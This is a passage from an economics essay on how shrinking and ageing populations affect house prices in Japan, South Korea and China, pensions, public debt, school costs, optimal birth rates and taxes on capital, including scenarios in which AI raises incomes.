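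Population still played a part. Japan's working-age population began to fall in the mid-1990s. Deng and colleagues report that Japan built more homes per person between 1965 and 1990 than any other advanced economy. Slower growth in demand would have made it harder to fill those homes and harder for prices to recover. But Japan's experience is poor evidence that population decline alone causes a crash.

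Prices have since started rising again. The land ministry's yearly survey, *令和8年地価公示の概要* (MLIT, 2026), shows that residential land prices rose by 2.1% in 2025, their fifth yearly rise. Consumer prices rose by about 3%, so the average plot lost a little real value.

### Tokyo and the rest

The national average combines very different markets. In the land ministry's (MLIT) survey, prices rose at 65.5% of residential sites and fell at 21.1%. In another survey, residential land prices rose by 1.0% nationwide in the year to July 2026, according to News On Japan's *Japan Land Prices Rise for Fifth Straight Year*. Prices for all types of land rose by 1.5% nationwide but by 5.4% in the Tokyo area, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

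New flats in the Tokyo area cost an average of 114.9 million yen (about 720,000 dollars) between April and September 2026, 21% more than a year earlier. Xinhua's *New Tokyo-area condo prices top 100 mln yen for April-September* (2026) gives an average of 179 million yen for central Tokyo. Average prices fell slightly in neighbouring Saitama and Kanagawa. Only 8,601 new flats went on sale in the whole area, so a few luxury towers can change these averages a lot.

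The differences extend to neighbouring suburbs. The economist Yukio Noguchi (2026) reports in the magazine *Toyo Keizai* that land price growth sped up in Musashino and Mitaka, in western Tokyo, but slowed in nearby Chofu and Fuchu. At the time, long-term interest rates briefly reached 3% for the first time in about 30 years.

Migration explains much of this pattern. Suppose 30 million of a country's 100 million people live in the capital. The population then falls by 10%, but the capital grows to 33 million because young people move there for work. The rest of the country shrinks by 19%, from 70 million to 57 million. If Glaeser and Gyourko's American figures applied, real prices would rise by about 2% in the capital and fall by about a third elsewhere. Limits on building would make the rise in the capital larger.

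Some smaller places also attract buyers. MLIT mentions resorts, where people want holiday flats and hotels need homes for their staff, and towns that families choose for raising children. It reports that residential land prices rose by 0.7% in 2025 even in Akita, the prefecture that has been losing people fastest. But the survey covers only 126 residential sites there and provides little information about remote villages.

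### South Korea and China

South Korea has a much lower birth rate than Japan, but its land prices have risen every month since March 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, they rose by 1.26% in Seoul and 0.14% outside the capital region (Lee 2026, *3분기 전국 땅값 0.62% 상승…서울 1.26%로 오름폭 확대*). Over a full year, that would be about 5% and 0.6%.

This comparison helps separate the effect of population from that of credit. Seoul and the provinces share the same central bank, so interest rates cannot easily explain the gap between them. Lending rules cannot explain it either, since the government has restricted mortgages most tightly in and around the capital. Seoul's own population has been falling for years, partly because homes there are so expensive, while the surrounding region has grown. People want to live near Seoul's jobs and universities, and a low national birth rate has not yet changed that.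 Most empty new flats are in the provinces.

In China, house prices fell soon after the population peaked, but most of the fall had other causes. In 2024 the population shrank by only 0.1%, while prices of new homes in large cities fell by about 5%. By Takáts's estimate, the smaller population explains about a fiftieth of that fall, and ageing explains perhaps another one or two percentage points. Prices had begun to fall in 2021, after the government limited borrowing by property developers, some of which went bankrupt and left flats unfinished. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that smaller cities had already built far more homes than new households needed. A shrinking population will make the extra homes harder to fill.

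### Who gains and who loses

Young buyers gain less from falling prices than it seems, because the yearly cost of living in a home falls only once rents do. In the first example, a home's price falls from 2,000 to 1,430 because people expect rents to decline. Each year, the new owner gives up 57 in interest, pays 29 for upkeep and tax, and loses 14 as the home's value falls. The total is 100, the same as before. Buyers do need a smaller deposit and loan, which may decide whether they can buy at all.

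Owners who planned to sell their home to pay for retirement lose the most. A home worth 300,000 dollars today will be worth about 222,000 in 30 years if its price falls by 1% a year. In a remote village, nobody may want it at any price. Owners who stay in their homes are better protected because they can still live there without paying rent. CEPAR, an Australian research centre on ageing, warns that people who reach old age without owning a home lack this security. Home ownership in Australia has fallen by 3 to 4 percentage points in two decades, most of all among the young.

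Some of the owners' losses benefit their children. Two only children who marry may inherit two homes and need just one. But if both homes are in shrinking towns and the couple works in a city, the homes may cost them more than they bring in.

Lenders can cope with a slow decline. Suppose a bank lends 180,000 dollars for 30 years at 4% on a home worth 200,000. After five years the borrower owes about 163,000. If prices have fallen by 3% a year, the home is worth 172,000, still enough to cover the loan. But if buyers suddenly change their expectations and the price drops by 29%, as in the first example, the home is worth only 142,000. Banks may then lend less, which lowers prices further.

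In shrinking towns, empty homes harm the neighbours too. Nobody maintains them, so they may collapse or attract arsonists, as AsiaNews' *Japan's demographic winter weighs heavily, as 1 in 7 houses empty* (2024) reports. They also make a street less attractive to buyers, and as property values fall, the town has less to tax to pay for local services. Glaeser and Gyourko found that shrinking American cities lose graduates in particular, while cheap homes attract people with less education. Prices and population can therefore keep falling long after the original cause has passed.

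### If AI makes people richer

If AI raised incomes enough, house prices could rise even as the population fell. By Takáts's estimates, if output per person doubled while the population fell by 30%, real house prices would end up about 40% higher once the age mix had stopped changing.

Most of that gain would probably go to land in sought-after places. AI and robots may make it cheaper to build a home, but they cannot create more seafront or more land within walking distance of a city centre. Suppose that a home in such a place costs 500,000 dollars, of which 200,000 is the building. If robots halve the cost of building and planning rules prevent any more homes, buyers will still pay 500,000 for the home, and the land's value will rise from 300,000 to 400,000. In a town with plenty of land, competition between builders would make homes 100,000 cheaper.

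Higher interest rates would lower house prices. In the simulation with transformative AI described earlier, the return on capital in 2050 is 7.4% instead of 2.8%. If AI raised the interest rate in the house-price formula from 3% to 7%, with costs still at 2%, the price of a home whose rent stays constant would fall from 2,000 to 1,110. In a sought-after place, rents might grow by 4% a year instead of 1%, and the price of a home there would then fall only from 2,500 to 2,000. After 20 years that home would be worth about 4,400, compared with about 3,050 without AI.

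The result also depends on who receives the income. If most of it goes to the owners of machines, they could outbid people who live on wages for the best locations, even in a country with many empty homes. AI could also make location matter less. If people can work from anywhere, or sleep in a driverless car on the way to the office, more places become good substitutes for the city centre. Some of the demand for central land would then move to cheaper towns, including a few that are now losing people.

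## Pensions, public services and living standards

Retired people live on their savings, help from their families and taxes that others pay. In European countries, taxes fund an average of 74% of what old people consume (Weil 2024, *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*). Most countries set up their pensions and public services when their populations were growing. As a population ages and shrinks, workers may therefore produce more each year but have little more to spend.

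### How output per person falls behind output per worker

Suppose the working-age share of the population falls from 60% to 50% over thirty years. If each worker produces as much as before, output per person falls by a sixth, or 0.6% a year. If output per worker instead grows by 1.5% a year, output per person grows by only 0.9% a year. After thirty years, output is 56% higher per worker but only 30% higher per person.

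A country can avoid some of this loss if more adults take jobs. If the working-age share of the population fell from 60% to 50%, raising the share of working-age adults with a job from 75% to 90% would keep 45% of the population at work. No large country employs 90% of its working-age adults, though, so higher employment can make up for only part of the loss.

South Korea faces a much larger fall. Weil calculates the ratio of working-age people to consumers, which falls by 27.5% between 2020 and 2050 if everyone has the same needs. If an old person needs 27% more than a working-age adult and a child needs 28% less, the ratio falls by 32.5%. These declines equal 1.1% to 1.3% a year, about as much as output per worker grows in many rich countries, so living standards could stall for a generation.

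By the same method, a population that shrank by 2% a year forever would have only 7.5% to 14.5% less to consume per person than one of constant size. South Korea loses more because it started with unusually many working-age people, few children and not yet many pensioners.

### Pensions need workers

In a pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay for today's pensions. The share of their wages that they must contribute is

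contribution rate = pension as a share of the average wage ÷ workers per pensioner

If a pension is worth 40% of the average wage, workers contribute 13% of their wages when there are three workers per pensioner and 27% when there are 1.5. Higher productivity does not reduce these rates if pensions rise as fast as wages.

Each generation also gets less back for what it pays in. If the contribution rate is constant, total contributions grow at the rate of workforce growth plus wage growth, which is also the return workers earn on their contributions. If wages grow by 1.5% a year, the return is 2.5% when the workforce grows by 1% and 0.5% when it shrinks by 1%. After thirty years, a contribution of 1,000 dollars pays back about 2,100 dollars in the growing country and 1,160 in the shrinking one. Private savings may not earn much more, because ageing probably lowers the return on capital too.

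Economic growth does help if pensions rise only with prices. If a pension keeps the same purchasing power for thirty years while wages grow by 1.5% a year, it falls from 40% to 26% of the average wage. With one and a half workers per pensioner, workers then pay 17% of their wages for pensions instead of 27%. Pensioners are no poorer than before, but they do not share in the growth.

*Aging, Population Projections, and Public Pensions* (İmrohoroğlu, 2025) explains that Japan's 2004 reform makes pensions rise more slowly than wages, to allow for the falling number of taxpayers and the rising number of pensioners. This greatly reduces what the system owes by paying pensioners less than they would otherwise have received.

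### Retiring later

When people retire a year later, there are more workers and fewer pensioners. The table assumes that everyone starts work at 20 and dies at 85, that the share of people at each age no longer changes, and that pensions are worth 40% of the average wage.

| Population growth per year | Workers per pensioner if people retire at 65 | Contribution rate | Workers per pensioner if people retire at 70 | Contribution rate |
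|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 3.1 | 13% | 4.7 | 9% |
| 0 | 2.3 | 18% | 3.3 | 12% |
| −1% | 1.6 | 24% | 2.4 | 16% |
| −3.4% (South Korea's birth rate) | 0.8 | 50% | 1.2 | 33% |

If the population shrinks by 1% a year, retiring at 70 instead of 65 brings the contribution rate below that of a constant population that retires at 65. At South Korea's birth rate, people would have to work until about 76 to do the same.

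Denmark has gone furthest in raising the pension age. İmrohoroğlu reports that it will rise to 70 by 2040, and to 74 by 2100 if the population keeps ageing. Other countries have found this harder. France passed a law in 2023 to raise its minimum pension age to 64, but its parliament voted two years later to suspend the increase. Later retirement also works poorly for people whose health or physically demanding work forces them to stop early.

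### Debts need output

A government can keep its debt constant relative to output if its budget surplus before interest payments, as a share of output, is

(interest rate − growth of total output) × debt ÷ output

Suppose government debt is 100% of output and the interest rate is 2% after inflation. If output grows by 2.5% a year, the government can run a deficit of 0.5% of output before interest and keep debt at 100% of output. If output grows by 0.5%, it needs a surplus of 1.5%. Each percentage point of growth lost therefore requires tax rises or spending cuts worth 1% of output.

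Output growth affects the debt in the same way whether it comes from more people or from more output per person. AI that made workers more productive could therefore replace population growth here, but not in a pension system that raises pensions in line with wages. A fall in interest rates would also help. If the interest rate fell by as much as growth did, the government would not need to tighten its budget.

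### How much taxes might rise

In the simulation by Benzell and colleagues, pensions rise in line with average income and governments raise payroll taxes to pay for them. The world's average payroll tax rises from 13.1% of earnings in 2017 to 25.4% in 2100, and pension spending rises from 5.8% to 11.9% of output. With the UN's older projections, in which births are higher, the tax still reaches 24.1%, so most of the increase comes from ageing that both sets of projections include. The choice of projections matters more for China, where the payroll tax reaches 38.1% with the newer ones and 28.1% with the older ones.

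A rise in the payroll tax from 13.1% to 25.4% cuts take-home pay by 14%. If wages grew by 2.1% a year, as output per worker does in the simulation, the tax rise would offset about seven years of wage growth. That is a large loss, but wages would still rise several times over by the end of the century. The total tax burden may be a greater difficulty, because the average tax on all income reaches 57% in Western Europe, and governments may struggle to collect that much.

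In the euro area, much of the adjustment comes by 2050. Weil cites an estimate that taxes would have to rise by five percentage points, to 46% of output, to maintain support for old people. Five times as much immigration would limit the rise to three points. Migrants help most when they arrive, since most are young, but *Is Low Fertility Really a Problem?* (Lee and Mason, 2014) points out that migrants also grow old and tend to adopt the birth rates of their new country.

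### Why more births would not help soon

In a chapter of the collection edited by Kearney and Pardue, Lisa Dettling and Luke Pardue estimate that if the US birth rate immediately returned to 2.1 children per woman, federal debt would be higher after thirty years than if the rate stayed at 1.6, because a child costs the government money for about twenty years before paying taxes. By 2055, federal spending on children would be 2.0% of output instead of 1.5%, while faster workforce growth would improve the budget by only about 0.3% of output a year in the final decade. These figures exclude most of the cost of schools, which state and local governments pay.

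By 2099, the extra births would leave Social Security, the American public pension system, with a yearly shortfall of 3.5% of taxable pay instead of 7.4%. This later gain is why Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, report that low fertility raises the programme's 75-year deficit by 18% as a share of payroll, even though higher fertility would make the next thirty years harder.

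Most of the pressure on the American budget comes from people already alive. Dettling and Pardue expect spending on Social Security and on Medicare, the health insurance programme for the elderly, to rise from almost 9% of output in 2023 to 12.6% in 2055. If the ratio of old people to working-age adults stayed at its 2024 level, spending would reach only 9.8%, and the federal debt would stabilise.

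### Half-empty schools

The cost of local services per person depends on how many people live in each place. A school with 15 pupils per class needs as many teachers as one with 25, and almost as much heating. In another chapter of the same collection, Jeffrey Clemens compared spending and enrolment in almost 9,000 American school districts between 1994 and 2019. In shrinking districts, a 10% larger fall in enrolment went with a 4.1% larger rise in spending per pupil. In growing districts, a 10% larger increase in enrolment went with only a 1.1% smaller rise in spending per pupil.

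A district that loses a tenth of its pupils cuts its total spending by only about 6%. By the same relationship, a district that loses half of its pupils spends a third more on each remaining pupil. These are correlations, and shrinking districts may also have poorer pupils who need more help. But it makes sense that costs are slow to fall, because parents fight school closures and districts find it hard to cut staff.

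Good management can make a large difference. Cleveland and St. Louis both lost half their pupils between 1999 and 2019. Inflation-adjusted spending per pupil nearly doubled in Cleveland but rose only modestly in St. Louis. Pupils in both cities were more than two years behind the national average, although St. Louis did worse after an adjustment for family background.

Clemens expects similar problems for hospitals and public transport. A transport authority can run fewer buses, but a hospital may have to close, and emergency patients then have to travel further. Governments in shrinking places must also keep paying the pensions of former staff from a smaller tax base, and falling home values reduce that base further.

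Migration within a country makes the problem worse in some places. *How an Economy Shrinks in Space* (2026) reports that the number of Japanese people in their twenties fell from about 18 million in the early 1970s to 11 million in 2025. About 34% of them now live in the Tokyo area, up from 20% in 1955. A village in northern Japan therefore has fewer children to begin with, and many of them later move to Tokyo. Its school can remain half empty even if national growth pays to keep it open.

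### The birth rate that leaves most to consume

Low birth rates also save money. Parents spend less on children, and a country with fewer new workers needs fewer new machines. Lee and Mason weighed these savings against the cost of supporting more old people, using data from 40 countries on what people earn, consume, pay in tax and receive at each age. They then calculated which birth rate would be best in the long run for each of several goals.

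| Goal | Average rich country | Japan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest government budget | 2.94 | 2.70 | 2.07 | 2.16 |
| Most earners per consumer | 2.27 | 2.33 | 2.04 | 2.33 |
| Highest consumption, if new workers need little extra capital | 1.78 | 1.88 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Highest consumption, if they need a lot | 1.48 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Actual birth rate, 2005–10 | 1.65 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 2.06 |

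The fertility rate that is best for the government budget is high because governments pay much of the cost of supporting old people, while parents pay most of the cost of raising children. When families' spending is included, the best rate falls to 2.27 children per woman. Including the cost of capital too lowers it below replacement.

Lee and Mason also derive a formula. If population growth rises by one percentage point, consumption per person changes in the long run by about this many per cent:

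(average age of consuming − average age of earning) − capital ÷ yearly consumption

Faster population growth makes a population younger. If the average age at which people consume is 48 and the average age at which they earn is 44, population growth that is one percentage point faster raises the number of earners per consumer by about 4%. If capital is worth four years of consumption, equipping the additional people costs about 4% of consumption. The two effects cancel, so slightly faster or slower population growth would make no difference to living standards.

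Lee and Mason conclude that a moderately low birth rate is good for living standards. A population decline of 1% a year has almost no effect on consumption per person in rich countries, but a decline of 2% lowers it by 4%, or by 7.6% if people live as long as the Japanese do. Marois and Lutz reach a similar conclusion in a 2026 article. In IIASA's *Is low fertility really economic threat*, Lutz says there is "no single 'ideal' fertility level" and governments should adapt social security and invest in education instead of pursuing a target.

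These results do not cover the lowest birth rates, such as South Korea's, which has since fallen far below the 1.25 in the table. The calculations also compare populations only after their age mix has settled, so they leave out the difficult decades before that. Lee and Mason estimate that in rich countries with birth rates below 1.6, the number of earners per consumer will eventually be about 20% lower than in 2010.

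They also assume that technology makes workers 2% more productive each year, however many people there are. If population decline slowed technical progress by 0.1 percentage points a year, the loss would exceed 4% within about forty years. Weil replies that educating more scientists is easier than raising the whole population and that, as in Jones's models, a single country can use ideas from abroad. In *There is no optimal population size*, Umapathi and Gailey (2025) call investment in people's skills and health the decisive factor, but also argue that birth rates will have to recover.

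### Japan's record

Japan is the best available test of these arguments because its working-age population has been falling since the mid-1990s. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) compares Japan's growth with that of other rich countries between 1991 and 2019. The table shows some of the paper's yearly averages.

| Country | Total output | Output per person | Output per working-age adult | Output per hour worked |
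|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.83% | 0.76% | 1.39% | 1.26% |
| United States | 2.58% | 1.63% | 1.65% | 1.53% |
| Germany | 1.38% | 1.25% | 1.47% | 1.31% |
| Italy | 0.70% | 0.52% | 0.79% | 0.71% |

Japan's total output grew 1.75 percentage points a year more slowly than America's, but its output per working-age adult grew only 0.26 points more slowly. Most of the gap in total growth arose because the number of working-age adults fell by 14% in Japan and rose by almost 30% in the United States. Italy did badly on every measure although its working-age population hardly changed, so ageing is not the only possible cause of weak growth.

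The fall in the working-age share of Japan's population reduced growth in output per person by 0.62 percentage points a year. Rising employment, partly among women, added 0.74 points. Shorter hours subtracted 0.61 points, as the average working year for full-time staff fell from about 2,000 hours to 1,800. So the Japanese took part of their gains as free time, which output per person does not measure.

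In *Japan is not doing well*, published on The Money Illusion, the economist Scott Sumner objects that output per working-age adult makes Japan's economy look stronger than it is. Many Japanese people over 65 work, and the measure includes their output but doesn't count them as working-age adults. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues counted everyone up to 69, Japan's growth fell to 1.21% and the gap with the United States widened to 0.37 percentage points. The gap is 0.27 points for output per hour, which includes older workers' hours. Sumner's objection is fair, but it changes the comparison only slightly. A more serious objection is that Japan produces only about 60% as much per hour as the United States, and we would expect a country that far behind to catch up.

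Japan has done less well since 2019. Its total output in 2024 was about the same as in 2019, while its population was 2% smaller, so output per person rose by about 2%, compared with about 9% in the United States. Ageing does not explain this gap, because the working-age share of Japan's population stayed at about 59.5% over this period. The share will fall again in the 2030s, when the large generation born in the early 1970s begins to retire.

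Other measures of living standards are mixed. Lee and Mason report that consumption per person rose by more than 2% a year between 2000 and 2007, but output per person grew far too slowly for that to continue. Average pay after inflation is little higher than in the early 1990s, partly because many of the new workers are part-time. But life expectancy has risen by about five years since 1990, to 81 for men and 87 for women.

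Japan's public debt is about 230% of output, so for each percentage point of growth it loses, it would have to tighten its budget by 2.3% of output to keep that ratio steady. Weil argued in 2024 that investors were not worried, since the government could borrow at very low interest rates. By 2026 the long-term rate had briefly reached 3%. Inflation had also been near 3% the year before, so borrowing still cost little in real terms. Inflation has also helped reduce the debt from more than 250% of output in 2020. The government cannot rely on this forever, because it must gradually replace its old low-interest debt with bonds at higher rates.

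Japan's economy has grown slowly as its population has declined, but living standards overall have not fallen. That is reassuring for countries with similar birth rates, but South Korea and China will age much faster. According to İmrohoroğlu, Japan had 52 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2023 and may have about 80 by 2100. The UN expects the figure to be well over 100 in both South Korea and China in the 2080s.

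### Do older countries do better?

In *No evidence ageing or declining populations compromise socio-economic performance of countries* (2025), Bradshaw and McDermott go further than Lee and Mason. They compared countries on nine measures, including wealth, income equality, patents, political freedom and healthy life expectancy, and found that those with older or slower-growing populations did better on average. They also followed individual countries over time. On every measure except corruption, most countries with a clear trend improved as their populations aged.

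This is weak evidence that ageing is harmless, because wealth itself makes populations older. People in rich countries live longer and have fewer children. Healthy life expectancy is an even clearer case, since longer lives directly raise the average age. The results over time have a similar problem. Wealth and education have risen in most of the world while populations have aged, but ageing may have had nothing to do with it.

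The comparison also provides little evidence about very old countries. Wealth rose most steeply between countries with about 9 old people per 100 of working age and countries with 16, whereas Japan has about 50. Bradshaw and McDermott accept that ageing will strain public finances, and recommend later retirement, better education and redesigned pensions. Their study does show that a country with an old population can be rich, free and healthy.

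### Taxing capital instead of wages

Adair Turner, quoted in Population Connection's *Experts*, thinks it absurd to fear a shortage of workers and a shortage of jobs at the same time. If AI does more of the work, fewer workers can support more pensioners. But a government that funds pensions by taxing wages can still run short of money, because more of the country's income then goes to the owners of machines.

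Benzell and colleagues expect capital to receive 37% of American income in 2050 if recent trends continue, 44% if automation speeds up and 60% with transformative AI. If pensions cost 12% of output, a tax on wages alone would have to be 19%, 21% or 30%, respectively, to fund them. A tax on all income would be 12% in every case. Taxing capital as well as wages would therefore make pension funding depend on total output, so AI could help pay for pensions.

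However, taxes on capital discourage investment. Suppose investors can earn 5% after tax in other countries, capital wears out at 5% a year, and the tax on its income rises from 20% to 40%. Machines must now earn 8.3% before tax instead of 6.25%, so investors build fewer of them. In Solow's model, output per worker ends up 8% lower if capital's share of income is a third, and 22% lower if it is 60%. As machines earn more of a country's income, the government has more reason to tax them, but the tax also reduces output more.

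Some taxes do less harm than others. A land tax is one, because the owner of a plot in central Tokyo cannot move it abroad to avoid the tax. A consumption tax reaches people who live on income from capital without taxing what they reinvest, though pensioners pay it too. Governments could also tax unusually high profits, such as those of a company whose AI has few competitors. This would be easiest for the countries where such companies are based. A country that buys its AI from abroad could tax the purchases, but not most of the profits.
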